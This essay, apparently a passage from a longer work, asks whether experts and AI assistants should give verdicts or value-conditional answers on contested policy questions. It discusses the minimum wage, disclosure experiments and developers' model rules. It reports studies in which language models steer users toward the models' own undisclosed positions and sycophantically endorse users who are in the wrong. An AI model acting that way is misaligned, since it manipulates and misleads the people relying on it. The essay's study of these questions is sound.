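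Schurz thinks that experts should report the probability of error and then explain what it means for people with different priorities. His example is an earthquake warning. Let p be the probability of a serious earthquake, H the harm it would do to you if you stayed at home, and L the cost of leaving. Staying has an expected cost of p × H, and leaving costs L whatever happens. You should leave when

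p × H > L, which is the same as H/L > 1/p.

If p is 5 percent, 1/p is 20, so the expert can say you should leave if you think an earthquake at home would be more than 20 times as bad for you as the trouble of leaving. This is a switch point like the one for the minimum wage, except that the listener weighs two possible mistakes.

Schurz chose the example because of the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people in April 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and a government official to several years in prison for giving the all-clear. The experts said they had only described the recent tremors as within the normal range. They won their appeal in 2014, but the official did not. Schurz argues that even if the tremors had raised the risk only from 0.5 to 1 percent, a mother might reasonably have left with her children while a farmer stayed with his livestock.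 On his formula, that increase would lower the threshold from 200 to 100. Anyone whose ratio lay between those numbers should have changed their mind, and they could not have learned that from a blanket all-clear.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 percent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, which could also be wrong. Schurz answers that this further uncertainty soon stops mattering. If the true figure is probably between 4 and 6 percent, the threshold is between about 17 and 25, and most people will make the same choice anywhere in that range.

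He deals less convincingly with Douglas's rat example. He would exclude the doubtful slides from the calculation, but if most of them came from the rats that received dioxin, this would make dioxin look safer than it is. It would be better to report the result both with and without those slides. He also points out that larger samples reduce both false positives and false negatives. With 100 rats in each group and the usual standard of significance, researchers would miss a 15-point rise in the cancer rate about 15 percent of the time, whereas with 2,000 they would almost never miss it or see one that wasn't there. But an adviser who has to report this week can't wait for a larger study.

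Carrier's own answer is to state how errors are weighed as another premise. An adviser can begin with "if it is better to overestimate side effects than to underestimate them", and someone who disagrees can discount what follows. For the minimum wage, the premise could be that it is worse to underestimate job losses than to overestimate them. A speaker who accepts it might use a loss of 1.4 million jobs instead of CBO's average, which would double the switch point.

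Nobody could make an answer conditional on every choice in a study, because ten decisions with two options each would produce 1,024 conditional answers. Carrier accepts that politicians can't settle the technical details, and asks advisers to state only the general principle behind them. One example is the precautionary principle, which allows action against a likely danger before there is proof. A general principle can be interpreted in different ways. Being cautious about a virus can mean being reckless with people's jobs, so the adviser also has to say which harm the caution is about. With that addition, Carrier's answer seems good enough for most policy questions. It exposes the value judgments that are most likely to change the conclusion, although it doesn't make the advice free of values.

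### One adviser for millions of people

When many people consult the same language model, they all get advice with the same leanings. Weber's students couldn't interrupt their professor, but they could go and hear another one. Similarly, when a newspaper columnist with odd priorities misleads some readers, other columnists with different priorities partly make up for it. Nothing similar corrects a model that gives the same verdict in millions of conversations.

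Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found that models push users toward a side. They put 220 contested questions to six models, forced each model to choose between two answers, and treated its choice as its position. Then, in new conversations, they posed as a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. When the user leaned against the model's position, 46 percent of replies criticised the user's view one-sidedly, compared with 16 percent when the user leaned toward it. Of all the replies that criticised the user's view, 85 percent didn't mention that the model had its own view.

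The models differed most on the 50 questions about public policy. Grok 4.6 tended to argue for its own position. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly agreed with the user's existing view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. Pradhan and colleagues warn that people who keep consulting the same assistant will drift toward its positions and that opinion will become more uniform. This is a prediction, since they measured what the models wrote and not what users later believed.

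Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* that even a reasonable verdict can do harm. When a question about what people should do or think has no established answer, they say, the main danger is that the model steers users toward a conclusion instead of helping them form their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, includes signs of this in its criteria for disempowerment. A user might repeatedly ask "What should I do?" and follow the reply uncritically, or treat the model's moral judgments as more authoritative than their own. The model might fill its reply with "you should" without helping the user think through the options.

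Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, connects the worry to medical ethics, where paternalism means limiting people's freedom for their own good. Weak paternalism interferes with how people pursue their ends, and strong paternalism interferes with the ends themselves. An assistant that answered a question about the minimum wage as though the user ought to care most about jobs would be doing something like strong paternalism, although advice is easier to ignore than physical restraint. Hofmann adds that patients can question a paternalistic doctor and hold the doctor responsible. With an AI system there may be no such person, and users can't easily tell whether it serves their interests or its developer's. He thinks that whether algorithmic paternalism is wrong depends on the context.

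### Conditional answers or mere restraint

The argument from scale supports restraint, but not conditional answers in particular. A model could also avoid spreading its verdicts by refusing every political question or by giving only balanced answers. Milli and colleagues propose a different remedy, simulation-augmented generation (SAGE), in which the model simulates members of a relevant population, asks for their views, summarises the replies and tells the user whom it consulted.

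Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, illustrate part of the design with the question of whether a country should have compulsory military service. The system might hold 1,000 simulated citizens and consult ten for any one question. They prove that it can choose the ten so that, roughly, a group with similar views that makes up 30 percent of the population gets at least three replies it finds acceptable. One simulated citizen might mention readiness for war, and another what young people would give up to serve.

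A user would learn from this which considerations matter to their fellow citizens, including some an expert might have missed. But a representative sample of opinion also reproduces common mistakes. If most people wrongly believed that conscription saved money, most of the simulated citizens would too. A conditional answer needs checked evidence that links the value to the policy, such as an estimate of what conscription would cost and how many trained soldiers it would provide. The two approaches could be combined, using simulated citizens for the values and research for the facts. Kraiczy and colleagues leave open how a model should combine the replies it collects.

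The autonomy argument supports conditional answers more directly if autonomy requires more than being left alone. Hofmann says it requires understanding, competence to make decisions, and voluntariness. A refusal to answer leaves the user's choice voluntary but doesn't improve their understanding. A verdict may improve understanding if the model explains it, but users who rely on verdicts get less practice at weighing things up, and Hofmann cites evidence that doctors lost some of their skill at assessing colonoscopies after working with AI. A conditional answer can improve understanding and still give users that practice. It also has an advantage over simply agreeing with users, as three of the models in Pradhan and colleagues' study tended to do. Someone who already favours a $17 minimum wage would still read that the estimate counts against it for anyone who puts jobs first, and would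 have to decide whether they do.

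## The case for giving a verdict

Many people who ask whether to support a $17 minimum wage already know that the answer depends on how much poverty matters compared with jobs. They ask because they can't decide how to weigh the two. Critics of conditional answers think an adviser who has reached a conclusion should state it. They argue that a conditional answer leaves the asker with the hardest part of the question, and that advice fitted to the asker's own values never tests those values. They also argue that some value judgments are better supported than others, and that people can check an adviser more easily when the adviser discloses a view.

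### Leaving the hardest part to the asker

A conditional answer can give a voter CBO's average estimates, which work out to seven jobs lost for every four people lifted out of poverty, but it doesn't say whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. Similarly, a surgeon who has seen hundreds of patients live with each outcome of an operation knows which outcomes they come to regret. Telling a new patient "if you value mobility, have it; if you fear complications, don't" leaves that knowledge out. This argument for giving a verdict is weaker for economists, who rarely see how the people in their data live with the results.

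The philosopher Kevin Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, raises a related objection to the kind of hedging that Betz recommended. He argues that a regulator who has to permit or ban a chemical gets little help from being told that it might cause cancer, and that choosing how much to hedge is itself a value judgment.

Defenders of conditional answers can reply that such answers don't have to be vague. "The rise is better if lifting one person out of poverty matters more to you than 1.75 jobs" is a precise claim that could be false, and a legislator who has a view about that trade-off can use the claim to decide.

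The adviser can help someone who has no view to form one. Suppose the $17 minimum were already law, and repealing it would create seven jobs for every four people it pushed into poverty. A person who opposes both the rise and the repeal can't be considering only the trade-off between jobs and poverty. Perhaps they dislike disruption, or think that taking something away from people is worse than never giving it to them. Discovering either would help them decide. But such questioning takes time and patience, and someone who has gone through it and still can't choose may reasonably ask what the adviser would do. The defenders' reply doesn't justify refusing to tell them.

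### Better and worse supported values

When an adviser puts the same "if" before every value, listeners may infer, often wrongly, that the adviser has no grounds for preferring one to another. Elliott mentions an argument, associated with Elizabeth Anderson among others, that people who want to keep values out of science wrongly assume that evidence can't bear on values. Suppose research showed that people who lose a job stay unhappy for years, even after they find another at the same pay. Anyone who had thought of job loss as a temporary drop in income would then have a reason to give jobs more weight. An adviser who knew this and wrote only "if you care most about jobs" would be withholding something the asker needed.

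The natural reply is that the adviser should report the finding and let it change the asker's weights. In this example, the adviser's extra knowledge is all empirical, so it belongs in the factual part of the answer. An adviser might also know moral arguments that the asker has never heard, for instance about whether harm to people who already have little should count for more, and can present those too. If the adviser gave only a verdict, the asker would have to take those arguments on trust.

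Some value judgments are secure enough that the "if" is silly. A doctor tells a parent to call an ambulance without adding "if you value your child's life." Defenders of conditional answers can drop the "if" in such cases without taking a position on relativism. The argument for verdicts is much weaker when the question is how to weigh poverty against jobs, where well-informed people who have heard the same arguments still disagree.

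Even an adviser who has weighed the values correctly may lack the authority to decide for everyone else. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, describes how American government agencies dealt with this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Scientists estimated how likely a harm was and how large it would be, and officials under elected politicians decided what to do about it. The scientists' authority came from their credentials and competence, and the politicians' authority came from voters. These two kinds of authority didn't conflict as long as the scientists appeared to make no controversial value judgments.

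Hicks thinks this arrangement defeats itself. A company that dislikes a policy can nearly always find a qualified expert with a reasonable technical objection to the evidence, so people end up arguing about science when their disagreement is about values. Opponents can use the same tactic against conditional answers. Someone who opposes the $17 minimum wage may find it easier to attack CBO's poverty estimate than to admit caring more about something other than poverty. But Hicks's remedy is to make expert government more democratic, which gives little support to experts who want to issue verdicts.

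### Disclosing the adviser's own view

Value judgments enter research at many points, as with the dioxin slides and the definitions of welfare, and Elliott doubts that scientists could leave them all to policymakers. If some are bound to stay hidden, the audience is better off knowing which side the adviser favors. Readers who know that an economist supports the $17 minimum wage have a reason to check a low estimate of job losses closely, but if they see only conditional answers, they may assume that no value judgments affected the estimate.

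*Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) compares this kind of openness with the rules that make authors disclose financial interests to journals. An adviser could disclose a priority ("I put poverty first"), a verdict ("I would raise it"), or both. Disclosing both is most useful because the audience can then see whether the verdict follows from the priority.

Defenders of conditional answers can accept nearly all of this, since an adviser can answer conditionally and then say which premise they hold. But they should resist replacing the conditional answer with a disclosure of the adviser's values. A reader who learns that an economist puts reducing poverty first can tell which way the errors might run, but not how large they are, and few readers could redo the analysis with other assumptions. A good conditional answer already includes some of that analysis.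 Disclosure could also lead people to dismiss a sound estimate because they dislike the values of the person who made it. Researchers have tested whether disclosure reduces trust in experts.

### Experiments on trust

Elliott and colleagues ran two online experiments in September 2015, with 494 and 482 American adults. Participants read about a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, and saw the final slide of Spence's talk on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. In the first experiment, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In the second, Spence recommended either stricter or looser regulation. Some slides also said that either economic growth or public health should be a top national priority, while others mentioned no values. Participants then rated Spence from 1 to 7 on qualities such as honesty and competence.

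In the first experiment, disclosing a priority for economic growth lowered Spence's rating by 0.75 points, and disclosing one for public health lowered it by 0.31. In the second, disclosing a priority for economic growth lowered it by 0.55 points, and disclosing one for public health made no difference. Disclosure did not significantly raise ratings in any subgroup, including people who shared Spence's priority. Among participants who put public health first, disclosing that same priority lowered the rating by 0.63 points when Spence found BPA harmful, perhaps because the finding looked too convenient. It did not lower the rating when Spence recommended stricter regulation instead. This is mildly encouraging for advisers who give verdicts, since it suggests that people tolerate values better in a recommendation than in a reading of the evidence. But the subgroups had only 67 to 171 people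 each, and Elliott and colleagues called their results exploratory.

Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 American adults and found no clear penalty for disclosure. Spence's average rating was 4.94 with a disclosure and 5.05 without one. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a penalty of up to roughly 0.3 points. Spence's values affected the ratings more than disclosure did. Spence scored about 0.6 points higher when putting public health first than when putting economic growth first. Participants' own priorities made no clear difference to that gap.

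It is unclear why the two studies disagree. Hicks and Lobato still found the penalty when they applied their own method to the original data, so the statistics don't explain the difference. They suggest that the Covid-19 pandemic had accustomed people to scientists talking about protecting public health. Their sample also had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so it could have missed a penalty among conservatives. In both studies, Spence gained about a full point by concluding that BPA was harmful, which is more than any penalty for disclosure.

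A larger and more recent study supports a position between a flat verdict and a conditional answer. In *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat*, Post and Bienzeisler (2024) showed nearly 6,000 Germans a news item that quoted a scientist on closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights or shooting wolves near homes. The scientist always reported a finding and favoured a policy. As an "epistocrat", he said the science settled the matter and politicians must act on it. As an "honest broker", he called his finding a good reason for the policy but said society should discuss how to weigh it against other concerns.

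The broker earned about 0.4 points more trust on a seven-point scale in the disputes over flights and wolves, whichever side he took. In the dispute over schools, he gained almost nothing when he favoured opening them and 0.15 points, a borderline result, when he favoured closing them. The gains were mostly among people whose own views the advice challenged, who are also the people most likely to stop trusting an adviser.

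Post and Bienzeisler tested neither a scientist who gave no recommendation nor one who said which policy follows from which value, so their result doesn't show that conditional answers earn more trust than verdicts. Modesty might explain the result equally well. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) found across five studies with 2,034 people that participants trusted scientists more when they saw them as intellectually humble, and an adviser can be humble while still giving a verdict.

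Open advocacy often does little damage to a scientist's credibility. In a 2017 experiment with a fictional climate scientist on Facebook, only one of six kinds of post harmed the scientist's credibility, a post in favour of nuclear power (PsyPost, 2017). In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 Dutch adults either a neutral text about replacing garden tiles with plants or one in which the scientist urged readers to do it. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible on average, though less so among people who worried little about climate change. However, few people feel strongly about garden tiles, and readers may have been responding to the advocate's mention that he had removed his own.

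Taking sides in party politics seems to reduce trust more. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less than those who read about its new design, and they trusted American scientists in general slightly less. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not rise significantly. According to Pielke, in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, the Trump supporters also asked for fewer of the journal's articles on whether vaccines work. A verdict on the minimum wage, which divides the American parties, is probably closer to this case than to the garden tiles.

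All these experiments measured trust, whereas the argument for disclosure is that it makes advice easier to check. Ratings of honesty and competence don't show whether a reader who trusts Spence less after learning Spence's priorities is making a mistake or reading the slide with the right amount of suspicion.

### Advice that confirms the asker's values

Suppose a user says that jobs matter most to them, and an assistant replies that this counts against the $17 minimum wage. The reply is accurate according to CBO's estimate. But the user leaves with the same priority, now backed by an official figure, and the assistant has given them no reason to question that priority. Critics see a risk of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them when they haven't earned it.

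Sycophancy has measurable harms. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them now well behind the frontier, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with people whose chatbot didn't flatter them, those who got a sycophantic one ended up about 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic replies more.

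The evidence on politics is more mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, and concludes that people's liking for sycophantic chatbots may create "echo chambers". But according to a summary of the same research in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), standard models had no effect on political attitudes, though models deliberately made sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes shifted them.

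Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is evidence against the echo-chamber worry. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, charitable giving and support for public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't push them further apart than having no chatbot.

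These findings are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering reply with a frank one, while Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a flattering reply with no reply. Slanted advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than no advice, because it usually contains some facts and a few objections. The studies also involved different decisions, and people may find it easier to consider the other side about an investment than about a quarrel with their sister.

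Defenders of conditional answers have a good reply to the sycophancy argument, because Cheng and colleagues mostly measured verdicts. "You did what's right for you" is a verdict that pleases the user. A sycophantic model can tell supporters of the $17 minimum to support it and opponents to oppose it. A conditional answer that covers several values is harder to tailor to the user, since supporters and opponents should receive the same text. It also shows whether a user's preferred policy serves that user's values, so someone who backs the rise to help teenagers into work will learn that the evidence is against them.

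The reply fails when the assistant asks which value the user holds and then discusses only that one, because it evaluates the policy without examining the value. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. This suggests that even an answer for one person should include the main drawback under some other value. A user who puts jobs first should still read that the rise would lift about 400,000 people out of poverty.

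### From human experts to AI systems

Some reactions to advice seem to depend little on who gives it. In another experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues showed participants the same replies but told some that they came from a person and others that they came from an AI system. The flattering replies had about the same effect under either label. This makes it more plausible that readers would respond to an AI system's disclosed values roughly as they did to Spence's, but the experiment was about personal conflicts and did not involve disclosing values.

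The case for disclosure assumes that the values an adviser states are the ones that influenced the advice. When a scientist claims to put public health first, other people can compare that claim with the scientist's career. A language model can make the same claim regardless of what influenced the rest of its reply, and it may make a different one in the next conversation. Disclosure by a model therefore needs evidence that its stated values predict how it slants its answers. That evidence is easier to get for a model than for a person, because researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times and change one detail each time.

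A popular model is also more like *Nature* than like a single scientist. If it openly sided with one party on the minimum wage, the other party's supporters might also stop believing its estimates of the effect on jobs. Disclosure wouldn't prevent millions of people from hearing the same opinion. It makes sense for a human adviser to answer conditionally and add a personal verdict when asked. A model with millions of users should need a stronger reason to add one, especially on questions that divide the parties.

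Unlike Spence's audience, who saw a single slide and couldn't reply to it, someone who hears a model's verdict can ask what the verdict would have been if jobs had mattered twice as much. This turns the verdict back into a conditional answer, but only for people who think to ask.

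## Which values an answer should treat as open

Nobody should answer "Should slavery be legal?" with "if you value liberty, no; if you value cheap cotton, yes", even though the question has the same form as "Should Congress raise the minimum wage?" So many people who like conditional answers would give a verdict where the values are settled, and a conditional or balanced answer where people still contest them. The hard part is deciding which values are settled. AI developers have had to write their decisions down, so their rules are a good test of this approach.

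### OpenAI's Model Spec

The most detailed example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, if a user asks a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should follow the strongest evidence. If a user asks a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. "Fundamental human rights violations" are an exception, so if a user asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, the model should say clearly that these are wrong.

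When a topic has several significant views, OpenAI wants the model to give the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". When a question has no moral ambiguity, the model should answer plainly. For example, it should agree that tall people may play sports, and that it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war.

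OpenAI's rules also forbid the model from refusing to discuss a topic merely because it is controversial. OpenAI regards such a refusal as an agenda in itself, because it endorses the status quo. But neutrality is a default that users and developers can override with an explicit instruction. A user who writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should get arguments for taxes. A developer can instruct the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model will then state that position to anyone who asks. OpenAI concedes that the person asking may not know about the instruction. That seems a serious gap, since the person would mistake the developer's opinion for the model's own.

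OpenAI has since updated the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly to address teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites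 its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

The ban on inferring a perspective matters for conditional answers because, under the new version, the model should also use past chats and memories to understand what people want. If a model remembers that a user is a union organiser, it could reasonably explain what a $17 minimum wage would do in that user's industry, but it should not guess that the user cares most about reducing poverty and leave out the lost jobs.

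### The model answer on taxing the wealthy

One approved answer in the 2025 version responds to the question "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" It first explains that higher taxes can raise significant revenue for healthcare, education and infrastructure, and that some proponents think them fair because the wealthy can afford to contribute more. It then gives the opposing argument that they could discourage investment, slow growth, weaken incentives and drive capital abroad. It concludes that tax rates involve "balancing revenue goals, economic impact, and societal values regarding fairness and efficiency".

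This answer is balanced and mentions values, but it doesn't explain which value leads to which policy. A reader who cares about growth can guess, but one who cares about fairness gets only the proponents' idea of it. Many opponents also appeal to fairness, since they think people are entitled to keep what they earn. The answer also doesn't estimate how large any effect would be, so the reader can't tell whether capital flight would cancel most of the revenue or hardly any. And "taxes on the wealthy" could mean taxes on income, capital gains or wealth itself, which have different effects.

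A conditional version has to choose one of these and supply an empirical link. For a small rise in the top rate of income tax, economists have a standard formula. High earners respond to a higher rate by working less, or by finding ways to report less income, so the government loses part of the revenue it would have collected if nobody had changed their behaviour:

share lost = a × e × t / (1 − t)

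Here t is the total tax on a high earner's last dollar. The elasticity e is the percentage by which high earners' reported income falls when the share of that dollar they keep falls by one percent. The term a is their total income divided by the part of it above the top-rate threshold. The formula includes a because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, while e is a percentage of total income.

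In *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011), Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez used US values of 1.5 for a, 0.25 for e and 42.5 percent for t. The share lost is then about 28 percent, so the government collects 72 cents for each dollar it would otherwise have raised. High earners are still worse off by roughly the full dollar, because avoiding the tax takes some trouble. The switch point is therefore 1/0.72, or about 1.4. A 2012 review by Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best estimates of e between 0.12 and 0.40, which would put the switch point between about 1.15 and 1.8.

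The conditional answer might then read:

> It depends on which tax you mean and on what matters to you. Take a small rise in the top rate of US income tax. High earners would report less income, so on a standard estimate the government would collect about 72 cents of each dollar it would have raised if nobody had reacted. If you care most about funding public services or narrowing the gap in after-tax incomes, that favours the rise. If you think people are entitled to keep what they earn, that counts against the rise however much it raises. If you care most about long-run growth, the rise is probably worse, though economists disagree about how much, and the effect also depends on how the government spends the money. If you care about both public services and high earners' incomes, the rise is better when a dollar of services matters more to you than about $1.40 in high earners' hands.

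It is no longer than the approved answer by much, and someone who disagrees with it can say where.

OpenAI comes closer to this form in an approved answer about dogs. Asked whether it is better to adopt a dog or go to a breeder, the model describes both options, then recommends adoption to someone who is "inspired to provide a home to a dog in need" and a breeder to someone with specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic dog. The adoption condition is nearly circular, because anyone inspired to take in a dog in need has already chosen to adopt. Still, the user learns which option suits which priority, and a model could answer questions about taxes the same way.

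### Testing the line

OpenAI's clearest criterion is the violation of fundamental human rights. It works for slavery and genocide, but people on both sides of many open questions also appeal to human rights. Opponents of euthanasia think it violates the right to life, and supporters think a ban violates a dying person's right to decide. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) prohibits slavery, but it also gives every worker a right to pay that secures their family "an existence worthy of human dignity". Someone could argue from this that the $7.25 minimum wage is a human rights violation and that the model should say so. The word "fundamental" is presumably meant to prevent this, but then the criterion depends on which rights are fundamental.

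Even with slavery, people disagree about which practices should be banned. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude "except as a punishment for crime", and in November 2024 about 53 percent of California's voters rejected a proposal to end forced labour in the state's prisons. OpenAI's rules are clear about how a model should answer a question about slavery. If a user asks whether prisons may force inmates to work, the rules give the model reasons to treat the question as open and reasons to treat it as settled.

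Another approved answer shows the same difficulty. It describes the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and mentions that some rulings "have drawn criticism" for falling short of human rights standards. That is sensible if the user only wanted to know what a jirga is. But some councils have ordered families to hand over a girl in marriage to end a feud, and if a user asks whether that is acceptable, the answer should be a plain no.

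Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have overdetermined answers, so the model learns little from them about difficult cases. The same is true of the 2025 examples about values, because the questions about genocide and tall athletes are easy and euthanasia is a standard example of an open question. The prison case would have been a more useful example.

Anthropic uses a different criterion in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people on every side of a political divide, and says that by default Claude should not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Anthropic adds that it does not justify false balance. If a user presses for an opinion,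 Claude may decline to give one while acknowledging that it has one. The approved OpenAI reply about affirmative action, by contrast, begins "I don't have any opinions on that".

Anthropic's criterion treats slavery as a settled question without a special exception, because no reasonable, informed person defends slavery. It also treats euthanasia as open, even if a large majority favours one side. Its weakness is the word "reasonable". If people count as unreasonable because they defend slavery, the criterion doesn't explain why slavery is wrong or help with a practice whose status is unclear. The model still has to use its judgment, and perhaps no short rule can avoid that.

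President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their contracts. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, but its wording would also cover a model with built-in opposition to affirmative action.

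The order gives no test for telling an ideological judgment from a settled one. Nobody is likely to object to a model that condemns slavery, but the order doesn't help a developer decide whether a judgment about prison labour is ideological. It is stricter about disclosure than OpenAI's rules, which allow a developer to slant answers without telling users. Conditional answers fit the order well because the user can see and reject the judgment in them.

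Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, would let the people on each side of a controversial topic decide whether an answer is neutral. They approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their perspective. Among the answers that the same percentage of each side would approve of, the model should give the one with the highest percentage. He calls this "maximum equal approval", and one advantage is that researchers can measure it. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with it, so a conditional answer could score well with both sides.

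However, the rule doesn't account for the size of each side. Suppose one answer would satisfy 90 percent of side A and 30 percent of side B, while another would satisfy 60 percent of each. The rule selects the second, even if side B is 2 percent of the population. That may be right for a small religious minority, but it is clearly wrong for people who want to bring back slavery. Stray's definition applies only to controversial topics, so someone must first decide that slavery isn't one.

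Developers can ask the public which values an answer should treat as open. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they disagreed. Surveys are a good way to learn whether users find a rule acceptable, but they can't show that the rule is correct, since a survey about slavery would once have given the wrong answer.

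### Unpopular premises and indefensible ones

Suppose an answer contains "if you value A, support the bill" and "if you value B, oppose it". The two clauses look alike even if 90 percent of people hold A and 2 percent hold B, or if nobody could defend B. An unpopular value and an indefensible one need different treatment, though critics call both fringe.

Abolitionists once won very few votes in American presidential elections. James Birney, the candidate of the antislavery Liberty Party, won about 0.3 percent of the vote in 1840 and 2.3 percent in 1844. Nearly everyone else who voted in 1844 chose James Polk or Henry Clay, both of whom owned slaves. An adviser who dropped every premise with less than 5 percent support would have dropped the only one of the three platforms that was right about slavery. Similarly, Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black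 and white people in 1958 and 94 percent did in 2021, though the arguments for letting such couples marry were just as good in 1958.

An unpopular premise matters less than critics suggest. Someone who wants to know which policy fits their own values doesn't need to know how many people share them. Popularity is relevant if they want to know whether a bill could pass, or if they treat other people's agreement as a sign that they haven't overlooked something. An answer that lists a popular value and an unpopular one side by side could mislead them on both points, but it would still tell them correctly what each value favours.

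Including an indefensible value does more harm, because mentioning something implies that it deserves attention. An answer on zoning that included "if you value keeping other races out of your suburb, support large plots" would suggest that a sensible resident might care about this.

OpenAI's rule gives a view attention based on how widely it is accepted and how well evidence supports it. This works well for factual disputes, because a theory that few scientists accept usually has little evidence behind it. Evidence settles less about values, so the rule depends more on popularity there. Applied literally, it would give a view held by 2 percent of people three words in a 150-word answer, and abolition would have received the same amount in 1844.

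### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave the premise out. Every answer omits most of what people value, and an answer about zoning loses nothing by omitting a racist premise. But omission is a poor way to treat an unpopular premise that might be correct. From 1836 to 1844, the US House of Representatives had a "gag rule", under which it set aside petitions against slavery without discussing them. Members who relied on the House to learn what was open to debate would not have heard the argument they most needed to hear. Omitting a premise for lack of space is more defensible, provided that the speaker discusses it when a user brings it up. An answer that omits more views will also score lower on measures of how many viewpoints it covers, but those measures don't show whether a missing view should have been included.

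A speaker could instead say how many people hold each value. This would correct the impression that A and B are equally common, but the figures are hard to find because pollsters mostly ask about policies. In 2021 the Pew Research Center found that 62 percent of Americans favoured a $15 federal minimum wage, and most of the rest wanted a smaller increase. That doesn't show how many put poverty ahead of jobs, since some supporters may have expected no job losses. The speaker also has to choose whom to count. Birney's 2.3 percent of the vote leaves out women, most free Black Americans and about two and a half million enslaved people, who could not vote. Some users will also treat the fact that 90 percent of people agree as a reason to agree.

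Labels may not fully correct the impression. Derek Koehler (2016) tested something similar to labels in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* Participants learned how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Some saw only this count, while others also read a comment from one expert on each side. The second group could tell from the count how many experts each comment represented, so they had the information they needed to discount the pair of comments. Yet they perceived less agreement among the experts overall than the first group did, and distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. On the high-consensus issues, they were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

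The psychological effect probably applies to values too. One "if" clause for A and one for B resemble one comment from each side, so readers may well overestimate the support for B even with a label attached. Koehler didn't test this, and an expert's argument may affect people more than a one-line premise does.

The reason for minding carries over less well to values. Agreement among 95 percent of climate scientists is strong evidence, so a reader who underestimates it will probably end up with worse beliefs about the climate. The same level of public agreement about a value is much weaker evidence, as the Gallup figures show. One could look to moral experts instead, and in a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about three quarters considered capital punishment impermissible. But many people would deny that philosophers know better than they do whether murderers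 deserve to die, while few would deny that climatologists know more about the climate.

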